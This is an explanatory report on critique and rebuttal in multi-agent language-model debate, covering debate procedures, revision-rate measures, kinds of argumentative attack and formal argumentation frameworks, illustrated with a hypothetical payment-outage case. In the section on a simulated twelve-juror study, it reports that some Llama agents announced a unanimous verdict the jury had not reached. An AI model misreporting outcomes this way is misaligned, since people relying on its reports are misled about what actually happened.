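# Critique and rebuttal among language-model agents

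## How language-model agents deliberate

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Researchers call a model an *agent* when it runs with its own prompt, and sometimes its own role, documents or tools, and exchanges messages with other agents. Several agents may run on the same model, in which case their outputs differ only because their prompts differ and the model picks its words partly at random.

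Since 2023, many research groups have had several agents work on the same question and exchange messages before making a joint decision, a process called *deliberation*. The most studied form is *debate*. In each round, every agent sees its peers' answers or arguments and may revise its own. A *proposal* is an agent's answer or plan, with the reasons for it. A *critique* is a message from a peer that gives a reason against the proposal or against its supporting reasons, and a *rebuttal* defends the proposal against the critique. Deliberation is meant to help agents catch one another's mistakes, but they can also talk one another into new ones. Researchers still dispute whether it works better than a simple vote among agents that never communicate.

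### The basic procedure

Much of the later work copies a procedure from Du, Li, Torralba and colleagues (2023), *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which was meant to help existing models reason better and state fewer falsehoods without further training. Each agent first answers alone, then receives the original question with the other agents' answers and answers again. In their main set-up, three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, debated for two rounds.

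*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the procedure compactly, using *y(i, t)* for the answer of agent *i* after round *t*. The first answer, *y(i, 0)*, depends on the question alone. In each later round *t*, the agent rereads the question, its own last answer and the answers *y(j, t−1)* of every peer *j* whose messages it can see, then writes *y(i, t)*. After the last round, a rule combines the final answers into one, usually by *majority vote*, which takes the answer that most agents give.

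All agents in this scheme write at the same time, so they cannot reply to each other within a round. An agent can rebut a round 1 objection in round 2 at the earliest. A debate in which agents read each other's messages only once therefore has no room for rebuttals.

The standard debate prompt does not require critique or rebuttal. The version in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), which follows Du and colleagues, includes the other agents' solutions and instructs the agent to treat their reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer with an explanation. The agent has to examine the solutions, but it need not identify which step of a peer's argument fails or respond when a peer finds fault with its own. A paper with "debate" in its title may therefore describe an experiment in which no agent criticised another. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) proposes a variant, TrueMAD, that aims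 to move beyond sharing answers to targeted engagement between peers.

### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate*, before there were models capable of it. They described a zero-sum game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

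Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska, the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge learns about both the problem and the solution without having to think of either. The proposal assumes that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as an empirical question. If so, agents that learn by playing the game should learn to be honest. In its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI hoped that people could one day use the method to train systems for tasks beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences. Debate was a way to train agents, and a trained agent could answer questions without debating.

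Liang, He, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, also used a judge, but theirs was a language model, and the debate took place while the system was answering. They wanted to fix what they called "Degeneration-of-Thought", in which a model that has settled on an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong. To counter this, one debater opens and the other is prompted to disagree and give its own reasons and answer. After each round, the judge either ends the debate or lets it continue, up to three rounds.

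In one example, debate corrected an error that self-reflection had missed. The question asked how many times a circle turns when it rolls once, without slipping, around another circle with three times its radius. The ratio of the circumferences suggests three, and a lone model confirmed this answer on reflection. The opposing debater objected that the small circle makes one further turn by travelling around the large one, which gives the correct answer of four. On 200 counter-intuitive questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% after reflection and 37.0% with debate, while the stronger GPT-4 scored 51.0% alone. The choice of questions somewhat favours debate, because an agent instructed to disagree with the obvious answer has an advantage when that answer is usually wrong.

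### What the designer decides

A designer must first choose the models. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found studies in which mixing model families accounted for most of the gain, though agents of very unequal ability can work poorly together. Pecher (2026), in the master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines*, argues for mixing on theoretical grounds. If reasoning works by having people with different views attack each other's arguments, then copies of one model instructed to cooperate will challenge each other too little.

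Mixing models in a debate risks bias when one of them also judges. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 400 translation debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, with each model opening 200. The judge chose the GPT-4 debater 120 times to 77 when that debater opened, and 136 times to 52 when it argued the opposing side. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as favouritism, but some of the preference may be deserved, since human raters also scored GPT-4's own translations higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

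A prompt can give an agent a role, such as critic, summariser or judge. Systems that write software sometimes have agents acting as a chief executive, a programmer and a tester. The prompt also sets how combative the agents are, and more combative agents do not always produce better results. When Liang and colleagues told debaters to disagree on every point, the debaters almost always did, and the translations were worse than under a milder instruction.

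The designer also decides which agents read each other's answers. In a decentralised debate, every agent reads all the others' answers. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only a few, which takes less compute. In a centralised debate, a single agent collects the answers and writes the new one. Choi and colleagues compared all three designs using five agents on seven standard test sets. After two rounds, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 73.8% when decentralised, 73.3% when sparse and 65.5% when centralised. With Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 69.3%, 69.9% and 60.9%. For Qwen, most of the loss under the centralised design came from the two arithmetic sets, and centralising did not lower scores on several of the others. These results don't establish that centralised debate is worse in general, particularly when the central agent runs on a stronger model.

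Agents may see only their peers' answers or the reasoning as well. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using five GPT-4o agents on exam questions over which the agents had initially disagreed. Individual accuracy was 36.9% before any exchange. It rose to 44.5% when agents saw only their peers' answers and to 45.9% when they also saw the reasoning. Showing the reasoning therefore added 1.4 percentage points, while increasing the amount of text processed across the whole test by about 55%. Reconsidering without seeing any peer responses was enough to raise accuracy to 42.2%.

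*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists smaller decisions that can also matter: the number of agents, their speaking order, the number of passes, and whether agents see each other's confidence scores. Longer debates are not reliably better. In Choi and colleagues' decentralised debates, the Qwen average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Liang and colleagues got their best translations by letting the judge stop the debate early, and forcing the debaters to continue made the results worse.

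Finally, the system needs a way to reach a decision. Tillmann finds three usual methods: a majority vote, a judge, and consensus, which he defines as no agent still disagreeing. Because the agents may never reach consensus, nearly every system also limits the number of rounds.

Pecher says that slight changes to a debate's setup produce very different results, with no clear explanation. A finding about "debate" therefore applies to one setup run on particular models, and may not carry over to others.

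### Counting changes for better and worse

Agents change their answers under every design. A *harmful revision* is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a *beneficial revision* is a change from a wrong answer to the correct one. Agents also change from one wrong answer to another, which counts as neither.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, turn these into rates. The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that end up correct. The two rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other yields nothing useful. To find the effect on accuracy one needs a third number, the share *p* of answers that were correct at the start. With harmful rate *h* and beneficial rate *b*,

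change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *h*.

Qu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered a question, saw only the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. When three peers gave the correct answer and three gave different wrong ones, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers (*h*) and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones (*b*). At these rates, an agent that starts with 60 correct answers out of 100 loses about 9 and gains about 13, while an agent that starts with 80 loses about 12 and gains about 7. More accurate agents therefore benefit less from discussion and can end up worse off, even if they correct wrong answers at twice the rate they abandon correct ones. The real rates would also change with an agent's accuracy, since the questions that a strong agent gets wrong tend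 to be the hard ones.

The rates also depend heavily on the peers' answers. The harmful rate rose to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, while the beneficial rate rose only to 51.5% when all six gave the correct one. These averages include large differences between models. When the peers were unanimously wrong, Qwen2.5-7B switched away from 95.5% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B from 18.4%.

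Whether agents appear to gain or lose from seeing peers' answers can depend on the choice of denominator. Hao and colleagues counted how many agents switched to a peer's bare answer after keeping their own when merely asked to reconsider. There were more beneficial switches than harmful ones (349 against 295), but the harmful rate was slightly higher, at 20.1% of the 1,466 agents that started out correct, compared with 19.3% of the 1,811 that started out wrong. Of the wrong agents, 891 had no peer with the correct answer, and excluding them raises the beneficial rate to 38%. After also adjusting for how many peers backed the agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues put beneficial switching ahead by 8.75 percentage points.

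Papers name and define these rates differently, so their figures are not always comparable. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) uses the same two rates under other names, but *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) divides harmful revisions by all changes of answer. If an agent starts with 80 correct answers and changes only two answers, both from correct to incorrect, its harmful revision rate is 100% by this definition and 2.5% by that of Qu and colleagues.

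The same comparison of errors fixed and errors introduced can suggest in advance where debate is worth trying. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) applies it to data cleaning, where one agent produces an output and another criticises it. Debate helps if the critic's objections lead to more correct repairs than spoiled correct items. With Claude 4 Sonnet, debate raised the score for repairing faulty data from 0.206 to 0.467 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a profiling task, where the model alone already scored 0.537, debate lowered the score slightly, to 0.519. The condition matched the direction of the change for all nine types of task. However, it uses a single number for the critic's skill at spotting errors and at leaving correct work alone, and these skills can differ widely, since a critic that objects to everything would catch every error but also reject all correct work.

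### The outage example

These measures require an answer key, which exists only in tests. Elsewhere, the agents must rely on each other's arguments alone. The following hypothetical case shows what that involves.

A company's payment system fails, and four agents have to find the cause. Agent A proposes that an outage at an outside vendor caused the failure, because both happened in the same hour. Agent B objects that an internal log records the failure at 14:11, nine minutes before the outage began at 14:20. Agent C replies that the log's clock was ten minutes slow, so the failure actually came at 14:21, one minute into the outage. Agent D cites a record from the time server, which sets the clocks on the company's computers, showing that the log's clock was exact.

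If the debate had stopped after C's message, A's explanation would have looked sound. D's message puts it in doubt again, although it doesn't mention the vendor. Which argument stands after all four messages? Whom should the agents believe if only D has seen the time-server record and the others cannot check it? If all four end up agreeing that the vendor was not to blame, is that evidence that they are right, or did A and C simply go along with whoever wrote last?

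## What counts as a critique and as a rebuttal

In the outage example, agents B, C and D each attack a different part of an argument. An argument consists of a claim, the facts behind it, and the step from the facts to the claim. Agent A claims that the vendor's outage caused the payment failure. The fact behind this claim is that both happened in the same hour, and the step is A's unstated assumption that two faults so close in time are probably connected.

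### Three kinds of attack

A *conclusion attack* gives a reason to think the claim is false. B's objection is a conclusion attack because, according to the log, the failure came nine minutes before the outage, and an effect cannot come before its cause. B does not dispute A's fact, since 14:11 and 14:20 are in the same hour.

A *premise attack* denies a fact that the argument rests on. For example, an agent might discover that the vendor gives its times in another time zone, so the outage began three hours before the failure.

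In an *inference attack*, the critic accepts the facts but denies that they support the claim. Suppose the vendor has a short outage nearly every hour. A payment failure at any time of day would then coincide with an outage, so the coincidence is almost no evidence for the claim.

If B successfully attacks the conclusion, the agents should rule out the vendor. If B successfully attacks a premise or the inference, A loses its only argument, but the vendor may still be to blame.

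The philosopher John Pollock distinguished attacks on a conclusion, which he called rebutting, from attacks on the step that leads to it, which he called undercutting. In his standard example of undercutting, someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. They no longer have a good reason to call it red, though it may still be red. Later theorists added attacks on premises. Pecher traces the field from models that treat an argument as a single point in a network of attacks to systems such as ASPIC+, which build each argument from premises and rules. This report calls Pollock's rebutting attack a "conclusion attack" to avoid confusion with "rebuttal".

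The outage example contains all three kinds. C accepts that the log shows 14:11 but denies that the failure happened then, which is an inference attack on B's argument. C also claims that the failure happened at 14:21, which an inference attack doesn't require. D then denies that the clock was slow, which is a premise attack because C's argument relies on the slow clock. These labels depend on how the arguments are worded. If B's premise were "the failure happened at 14:11" instead of "the log shows 14:11", C's message would be a premise attack. Formal rules can determine which arguments stand at the end of such a chain, but only after someone has decided what each message attacks.

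### Messages that resemble critiques

"I don't think it was the vendor" is a bare disagreement. A learns that a peer disagrees but not why. "An expired security certificate caused it" is a rival proposal. If the failure had only one cause, the two proposals cannot both be right, but the message gives no reason to prefer either. It becomes a critique when the agent adds evidence that the certificate was the only cause, because that evidence counts against A's claim. "What shows that our payments even pass through this vendor?" is a request for evidence. It gives no reason to reject A's claim, though it may reveal that A lacks the evidence.

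Researchers define critique and rebuttal in different ways. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) had five agents, all running on the open model Qwen2.5-72B, work together to score a school essay. Each agent spoke once. One proposed a score, one gave evidence, one linked the evidence to the score, one could contest it and one decided. Two people then labelled the moves in every message, using a scheme that other researchers had developed for human conversation. In this scheme, an *objection* denies that another statement is true, and a *challenge* raises a problem that the group must deal with before it can agree. One of the paper's sample objections only proposes a different score, which is a rival proposal by the definitions above. One of its sample challenges finds fault with the essay, not with anything another agent wrote. A count of "objections" or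 "challenges" may therefore include messages that don't criticise anyone's argument.

The same experiment gives little reason to think that more criticism leads to better decisions. The agents matched the human score on 20 of 72 essays. In the debates that missed it, they tended to connect proposals, challenges and responses to one another but not to the scoring guide. Khatri and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to require agents to cite the guide. Exact matches rose to 29, although 8 of the original 20 no longer matched. The number of messages with an objection fell from 57 to 12. These results don't show that objections reduced accuracy, because essays that are hard to score could lead to both dispute and error, and the new prompts also barred two agents from proposing scores.

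### Rebuttals and the burden of proof

A rebuttal has to address the critic's reason. If A answers B by saying again that the two events happened in the same hour, the reply is repetition. If A says that the vendor has had three outages this year, A has changed the subject. The point may support A's claim, but it doesn't explain how the failure could come first. If A says "then the vendor didn't start the failure, but it may have prolonged it", the reply is a concession, because A has weakened the claim. Only C's message is a rebuttal. C defends another agent's proposal by attacking B's argument, so one message can be both a rebuttal and a critique.

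The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply a reason or lose the point, and it determines who has to speak next. A makes a claim and so owes a reason for it. A's reason is the coincidence, which is weak but enough that anyone who disagrees must now say why. B does so by citing the log, which A or someone defending A must then answer. C answers that the clock was slow, but this is a new factual claim, and C never provides the evidence it requires. D could have asked for that evidence. Instead, D produces the time-server record, which puts the burden back on whoever still wants to blame the vendor.

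Lawyers separate this shifting duty from the burden of persuasion, which stays with one side and determines the outcome if the evidence is inconclusive. If A bears that burden and the debate is unresolved, the agents do not blame the vendor. Which side should bear it depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A company that could switch to a backup vendor for free might act on A's proposal until someone disproves it. Requests for evidence also need a limit, because an agent that only asks questions never takes on a burden of its own and could stall any proposal indefinitely.

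The standard debate prompt gives no agent a burden of proof, but some designs borrow their order of speaking from the courts. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) describes a design in which a plaintiff argues that the answer to a question is yes, a defendant argues that it is no, the plaintiff replies, and a judge decides. Because the plaintiff has the last word, the outage debate would end with C's message under this order, and D could never show that the clock was right.

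### Do agents answer objections?

*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks replies one demand at a time. In its system, one agent proposes biological explanations for an unexpected experimental finding and another criticises them, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 then splits each critique into separate demands and labels how the reply handled each one. B's critique contains one demand, that A explain how an outage could cause an earlier failure. The table shows how the labels would apply to four possible replies, and how often each label occurred among 332 demands from four research problems in the study.

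| Label | What the reply does | Possible reply to B | Share of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdraws, corrects or weakens the claim | "Then the vendor didn't cause it." | 61% |
| Answered | Gives a reason, evidence or a stated ground for refusing the demand | "The log's clock was ten minutes slow." | 27% |
| Partly addressed | Takes up the demand but leaves part of it unmet | "The clock may be wrong, but I can't say by how much." | 9% |
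| Dropped | Never takes up the demand | "This vendor has had three outages this year." | 3% |

The proposer hardly ever ignored a demand, but it conceded more than twice as often as it defended its position. The labels don't show whether it was right to concede, because the judge was instructed to ignore whether either side was scientifically correct. For example, C's claim about the clock would count as "answered" even though D's record contradicts it. A high rate of concession could mean that the critic found real errors, or that the proposer yields to almost anything, as some reviewers do when given an empty rebuttal. The labels come from a single judge in the same model family as the agents.

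Byun and colleagues also ran the system repeatedly from the same opening hypotheses. Without critique, the reruns always ended with the same biological mechanisms. With one round of critique, 58% to 76% of the matched hypotheses, depending on the problem, differed in mechanism between reruns. Going from one round to five added almost no difference. Critique changed the hypotheses, but the direction of the change depended heavily on chance. This suggests that the critic did not keep finding the same decisive flaw, though it may have raised different sound objections each time. The percentages depend on what counts as a different mechanism. When Byun and colleagues replaced the first step of a causal chain, the judge classified the mechanism as new in 83% of cases with their full instructions and in 38% with none.

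Other researchers use "engagement" to mean something quite different. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measure it by how far agents change their positions, weighted by the quality of their reasoning. An agent's position *x* runs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a model rates the reasoning in each message with a score *q* from 0 to 1. The contribution of one agent in round *t* is

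*q(t)* × |*x(t)* − *x(t−1)*|,

and the engagement score is the average over all agents and all rounds after the first. An agent that moves from 2 to −1 with middling reasoning (*q* = 0.5) contributes 1.5. An agent that answers every objection perfectly and stays at 2 contributes nothing. Byun and colleagues would label all of the second agent's replies "answered". The formula captures willingness to change one's mind, which is worth knowing in a debate about policy, where Pitre and colleagues mainly apply it. It cannot distinguish an agent that ignores its critics from one that refutes them.

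### Do arguments change positions?

An agent can reply to an objection without the reply affecting its answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, from 2025, examined how agents changed their answers in logic puzzles, where each step has a known solution. Every player is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out each player's role from the players' statements. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is telling the truth. If an agent concludes that all three are knights, a peer can object that Olivia's statement would then be false. In fact, Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave, and a fourth player, Peter, is the spy.

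Most teams had three agents, running on 2025 models such as GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and two Qwen models. Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The team then discussed the players one at a time, and after each discussion every agent could change its answer for that player. A majority vote on each player produced the team's solution. Teams solved 17% of the four-player puzzles before discussion and 69% after it. With eight players, the figures were 3% and 36%. No agent went through the puzzle step by step alone for comparison, so some of this gain may have come from that process rather than from the discussion.

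Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Among agents that began in an incorrect majority, 34.4% ended up correct with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% with Flash-Lite in one of its teams. The paper calls all of these "correction rates", although agents in a correct majority already had the correct answer. The 97% figure shows that agents rarely abandoned a correct answer that most of their peers shared. It is weak evidence of how they respond to arguments, because the majority also had the better arguments.

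The low figures for incorrect majorities are more informative, but they too have more than one explanation. In a team of three, an agent in an incorrect majority has at most one peer with the correct answer, and that peer may argue badly. Agents in the minority tended to keep their first answer, and they kept correct answers more often than they gave up wrong ones, so whether an agent changed its answer did not depend only on how many peers disagreed with it.

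In some of the debates, another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated how sound each argument was. Agents that followed highly rated arguments, whether their own or a peer's, ended up correct more than 90% of the time. Agents that did not, except for Flash-Lite, were correct less than 55% of the time. Good arguments may have led agents to the right answer, but DeepSeek-R1 would also tend to rate arguments for the correct answer highly if it could solve the puzzles itself. Following a highly rated argument would then often mean choosing the correct answer.

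Agents changed their minds far less in a simulated jury. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve agents received the case file and the personalities of the film's jurors. All ran on either GPT-4o, a 2024 model, or Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025. They voted after every twelve messages, and the debate ended when they were unanimous or three votes in a row brought no change. The jury failed to reach a verdict in 17 of 18 runs.

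Ersoz varied the instructions and ran each combination of model and instructions three times. GPT-4o juries averaged 1.0 vote changes per run under the standard prompt, 1.0 when Ersoz told jurors to update their position if a counter-argument was sound, and 0.7 when jurors had no assigned starting vote. Llama juries averaged 2.0, 6.0 and 3.3 under the same conditions, and the only acquittal came from a Llama jury with no assigned votes. The agents cited most of the evidence in every run but seldom referred to what another juror had said, and those that cited more evidence did not change their votes more. Some Llama agents announced a unanimous verdict that the jury had not reached. A transcript can therefore contain apparent concessions that no juror made, which is a good reason to collect votes separately.

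Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because it was trained more heavily on human ratings of its answers, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways cannot establish this. The characters are also an obvious source of stubbornness. One juror's prompt describes him as absolutely certain that the defendant is guilty, so an agent that refuses to change its position is playing the role well. The jury results also conflict less with the puzzle results than they first appear to, because in both studies most agents that started in a majority stayed there.

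Pecher tested more directly whether the content of criticism matters. Four models of very different sizes, from Ministral 3B to Mistral Large, answered 100 questions about common misconceptions over four rounds. When they exchanged real critiques, their scores moved closer together and the group improved. When irrelevant information replaced the critiques, the larger models barely changed and the smaller ones became erratic and less accurate. The improvement therefore depended on the content of the critiques. Critique also requires a question that agents can reason about. When a question depended on the exact words the Queen speaks to her mirror in Disney's *Snow White*, the agents talked past one another because each could only insist on what it remembered.

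### Assigned critics

Designers often try to guarantee disagreement by telling an agent to attack or defend a proposal, whatever it would otherwise conclude. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) examined what happens when the facts contradict such a role. A charitable advocate had to look for what was right in a political statement, and a critical advocate had to challenge it. Both received a fact-check of the statement and rated its factual quality from −2 to 2. Another model, Mistral Large, then read each advocate's text and judged which side it had taken.

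Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the charitable advocate, kept to its role in every text where it rated the statement positively, in 51% of those where it gave a 0, and in none where the rating was negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the critic, kept to its role in every text where it gave a −2, in 78% of those where it gave a −1, and in none of the 56 where it gave 0 or higher. Both models therefore dropped their roles in every text where their rating contradicted the role. Dietrich concludes that the charitable role is harder to sustain against the facts, because the critic kept to its role in 78% of texts rated −1, but a negative rating supports the critic's role.

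The advocates produced these ratings themselves, so the results show that they would not argue against their own view of the facts, correct or not. The wording of the role also mattered. Under an earlier prompt, which said that the fact-check always took priority over the role, only 10% of Claude's texts came across as charitable. Under the later prompt, Mistral Large was a more dependable advocate than Claude. On English statements, 67% of its texts stayed charitable, compared with 39% of Claude's. When Mistral Large rated the statement −1, 31% of its texts stayed charitable. However, Mistral Large was also the judge, so it was assessing its own writing in this comparison.

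A critic that drops its role by no longer attacking a claim it judges to be true is at fault if the purpose is to hear the best case for each side, but not if the purpose is to find the right answer. Gemini's behaviour suggests that a model told to criticise does not always invent flaws, at least when it is given a fact-check. However, Liang and colleagues got worse translations from debaters told to disagree on every point, which suggests that models sometimes do invent flaws when told to criticise.

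In another design, Steging and colleagues gave critics more specific tasks. One agent answers a yes-or-no question and then faces four critics, all played by a single model. One critic rebuts or undermines its arguments, one questions its assumptions and definitions, one looks for faults in its logic, and one offers other interpretations. These tasks cover all three kinds of attack, along with requests for evidence and rival proposals. On 1,250 questions, mostly legal, GPT-5-mini scored no better with the critics than when it answered once on its own. When the two final answers differed, the one reached with critics was right 42.6% of the time.

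The critics may not have caused all of these differences, because two runs of the same model can disagree by chance. On the 250 questions about privacy policies, three agents that voted without discussion differed from the lone model 8 times. The agent with critics differed from it 16 times and was right in 7 of those cases. The critics may have raised false objections that misled the agent, or sound ones that it failed to use, and we cannot tell which from the final answers. None of these experiments checked each objection against known flaws. Such a check would have to include proposals with no flaws, so that any objection counts as a false alarm.

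## Working out which arguments survive

The usual formal method for working out which arguments survive a debate goes back to 1995, when the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring the content of arguments and recording only which ones attack which.

### Attack and defence

Dung's *abstract argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and an *attack relation*, which lists every pair in which one argument attacks another. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the arguments of agents A, B, C and D in the outage example. The attack relation is then

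*d* → *c* → *b* → *a*.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. A set *defends* an argument if, for each of that argument's attackers, some member of the set attacks the attacker. For example, {*d*} defends *b* because *d* attacks *c*, the only attacker of *b*. An argument with no attackers needs no defence, so even the empty set defends it.

The *grounded extension* is the most cautious set of arguments worth accepting. To compute it, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, start with the empty set, replace it with everything it defends, and repeat until nothing changes. For the outage debate, this takes three steps:

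1. The empty set defends only *d*, which has no attackers. The set becomes {*d*}.
2. {*d*} defends *d* and *b*. The set becomes {*d*, *b*}.
3. {*d*, *b*} again defends *d* and *b*, so the calculation stops.

A's explanation does not survive because *b* attacks it and the only argument against *b* is *c*, which is not in the set. Without D's message, *c* would have no attackers. The set would then start as {*c*} and grow to {*c*, *a*}, so A's explanation would survive.

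The calculation does not test whether the evidence behind an argument is real. D's argument survives only because nobody has answered it, and it would survive even if D had invented the time-server record. The framework also does not distinguish between conclusion, premise and inference attacks, since any of them would remove *a* in the same way.

Arguments can also attack each other in a circle. Suppose that C and D never spoke, and that a second log records the failure at 14:25. An argument *e* based on this log and argument *b* attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. *Preferred extensions* are less cautious. Each is a conflict-free set that defends all its own members and isn't part of a larger such set. The preferred extensions here are {*b*} and {*e*, *a*}, and someone has to choose between them. When a graph has no circles, the grounded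 extension is the only preferred extension.

### Degrees of strength

Other methods give each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and let arguments support each other as well as attack. A common rule is DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues introduced in 2016. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, use it to check whether summaries preserve the balance of a debate. Each argument starts with a *base score* β, its strength before anyone weighs the other arguments. If its attackers have strengths *s*₁ to *sₙ*, their combined force is

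*v*⁻ = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *sₙ*).

The same formula gives the combined force *v*⁺ of the supporters, and either force is 0 if there are no such arguments. The final strength is

β − β(*v*⁻ − *v*⁺) if *v*⁻ is at least *v*⁺, and

β + (1 − β)(*v*⁺ − *v*⁻) if *v*⁺ is larger.

An argument with one attacker and no supporters therefore ends up with its base score multiplied by one minus the attacker's strength. With every base score at 0.5, the outage debate gives

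- *d* = 0.5
- *c* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- *b* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375
- *a* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.3125.

Strengths show how much each message mattered. A's explanation starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 after B's objection, recovers to 0.375 after C's reply and drops to 0.3125 after D's. Strengths can also lead to a different decision from the grounded extension. After C's message, the grounded extension contains *a*, but its strength of 0.375 is below the 0.5 cut-off that Han and colleagues use for accepting a claim. Under DF-QuAD, C's reply weakens B's objection without removing it, so the objection still lowers the strength of *a*.

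The results depend heavily on the base scores. If A's explanation had started above 0.8 instead of at 0.5, it would have ended above 0.5 despite the same objections. Support can also raise it above 0.5. If someone adds that the vendor's outages have stopped payments before, and this argument has a strength of 0.5, A's explanation rises to 0.5625, even though the failure still comes before the outage in the log. DF-QuAD weighs a potentially decisive objection against weak support as though both were matters of degree. Someone could prevent this by giving B's objection a very high base score, but they would first have to recognise that the objection was decisive and the log was sound.

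Repeating an objection can also lower *a* further. If three agents make B's objection in different words and the graph contains all three versions, *a* falls to 0.0625 before anyone replies, compared with 0.25 for a single version. The grounded extension would be the same in both cases.

Even with the base scores fixed, the strengths depend on the rule used to calculate them. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called quadratic energy, which would give A's explanation a strength of about 0.42. The order of the four arguments stays the same, but a strength of 0.31 doesn't mean that there is a 31% chance the vendor is to blame. Cunningham and colleagues tried base scores of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 for speeches in the European Parliament and reached the same broad conclusions with each, but this is a narrow range.

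### Joining models to graphs

A language model can write the arguments while an ordinary program, the *solver*, works out which survive. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) divide the work this way in *Rashomon Memory*. In their example, a company once gave a client a 15% discount and must now decide whether to offer similar terms to the client's subsidiary. One agent has recorded the discount as a gesture of trust, another as lost profit and a third as a legal precedent. Each agent proposes its interpretation and may attack the others'. The solver then computes the grounded extension without using the content of any message. If one proposal survives, the system returns it, and if several survive, it combines them. If they all attack one another, it reports the disagreement.

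The solver always produces the same result for a given graph. The graph is less dependable because models write both the proposals and the attacks. Sadowski and Chudziak regard its reliability as the central open problem.

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, leave less to the model's judgement. Their system negotiates the requirements for a new piece of software. Five agents, all running on the small 2024 model GPT-4o mini, represent safety, efficiency, energy use, security and legal or ethical responsibility. They negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds. A model then labels each message as a proposal, a critique or a refinement, meaning a revised proposal, and three rules supply the attacks:

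- A critique attacks the proposal that it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal that it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique that it resolves.

The model's only direct judgment is whether requirements from separate negotiations conflict. ArgRE adds an attack between two such requirements if the model's reported confidence that they conflict is at least 0.85. No pair reached this threshold in the main runs. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5, ArgRE added 18 such attacks in a driverless-car project and 9 in a bookkeeping project.

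The rules still rely on the model's labels, so a refinement wrongly labelled as resolving a critique will defeat that critique. An example from the driverless-car project shows how much one attack can matter. The Safety and Efficiency agents disagree about how long the car may take to combine data from its sensors.

| No. | Message | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety: allow 500 milliseconds | 2, 3 |
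| 2 | Efficiency: too slow, the limit is 30 milliseconds | 3, 6 |
| 3 | Safety: a fast check within 30 milliseconds, and a thorough one within 500 for anomalies | 4, 5 |
| 4 | Efficiency: run the thorough check in the background and add a fallback | 5 |
| 5 | Safety: a final design that meets these conditions | none |
| 6 | Efficiency: accept the final design | none |

Messages 5 and 6 survive because they have no attackers. Together they attack both attackers of message 1, so the grounded extension is {1, 5, 6}. This set includes both the final design and the 500-millisecond proposal that the agents had abandoned. Cheng and colleagues explain that message 1 records the original aim and that a later stage merges it into the final design. However, their diagram of the same debate shows only messages 5 and 6 surviving. The diagram would be correct if message 5 also attacked message 1. Adding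 that attack seems reasonable, since the final design replaces the original proposal too.

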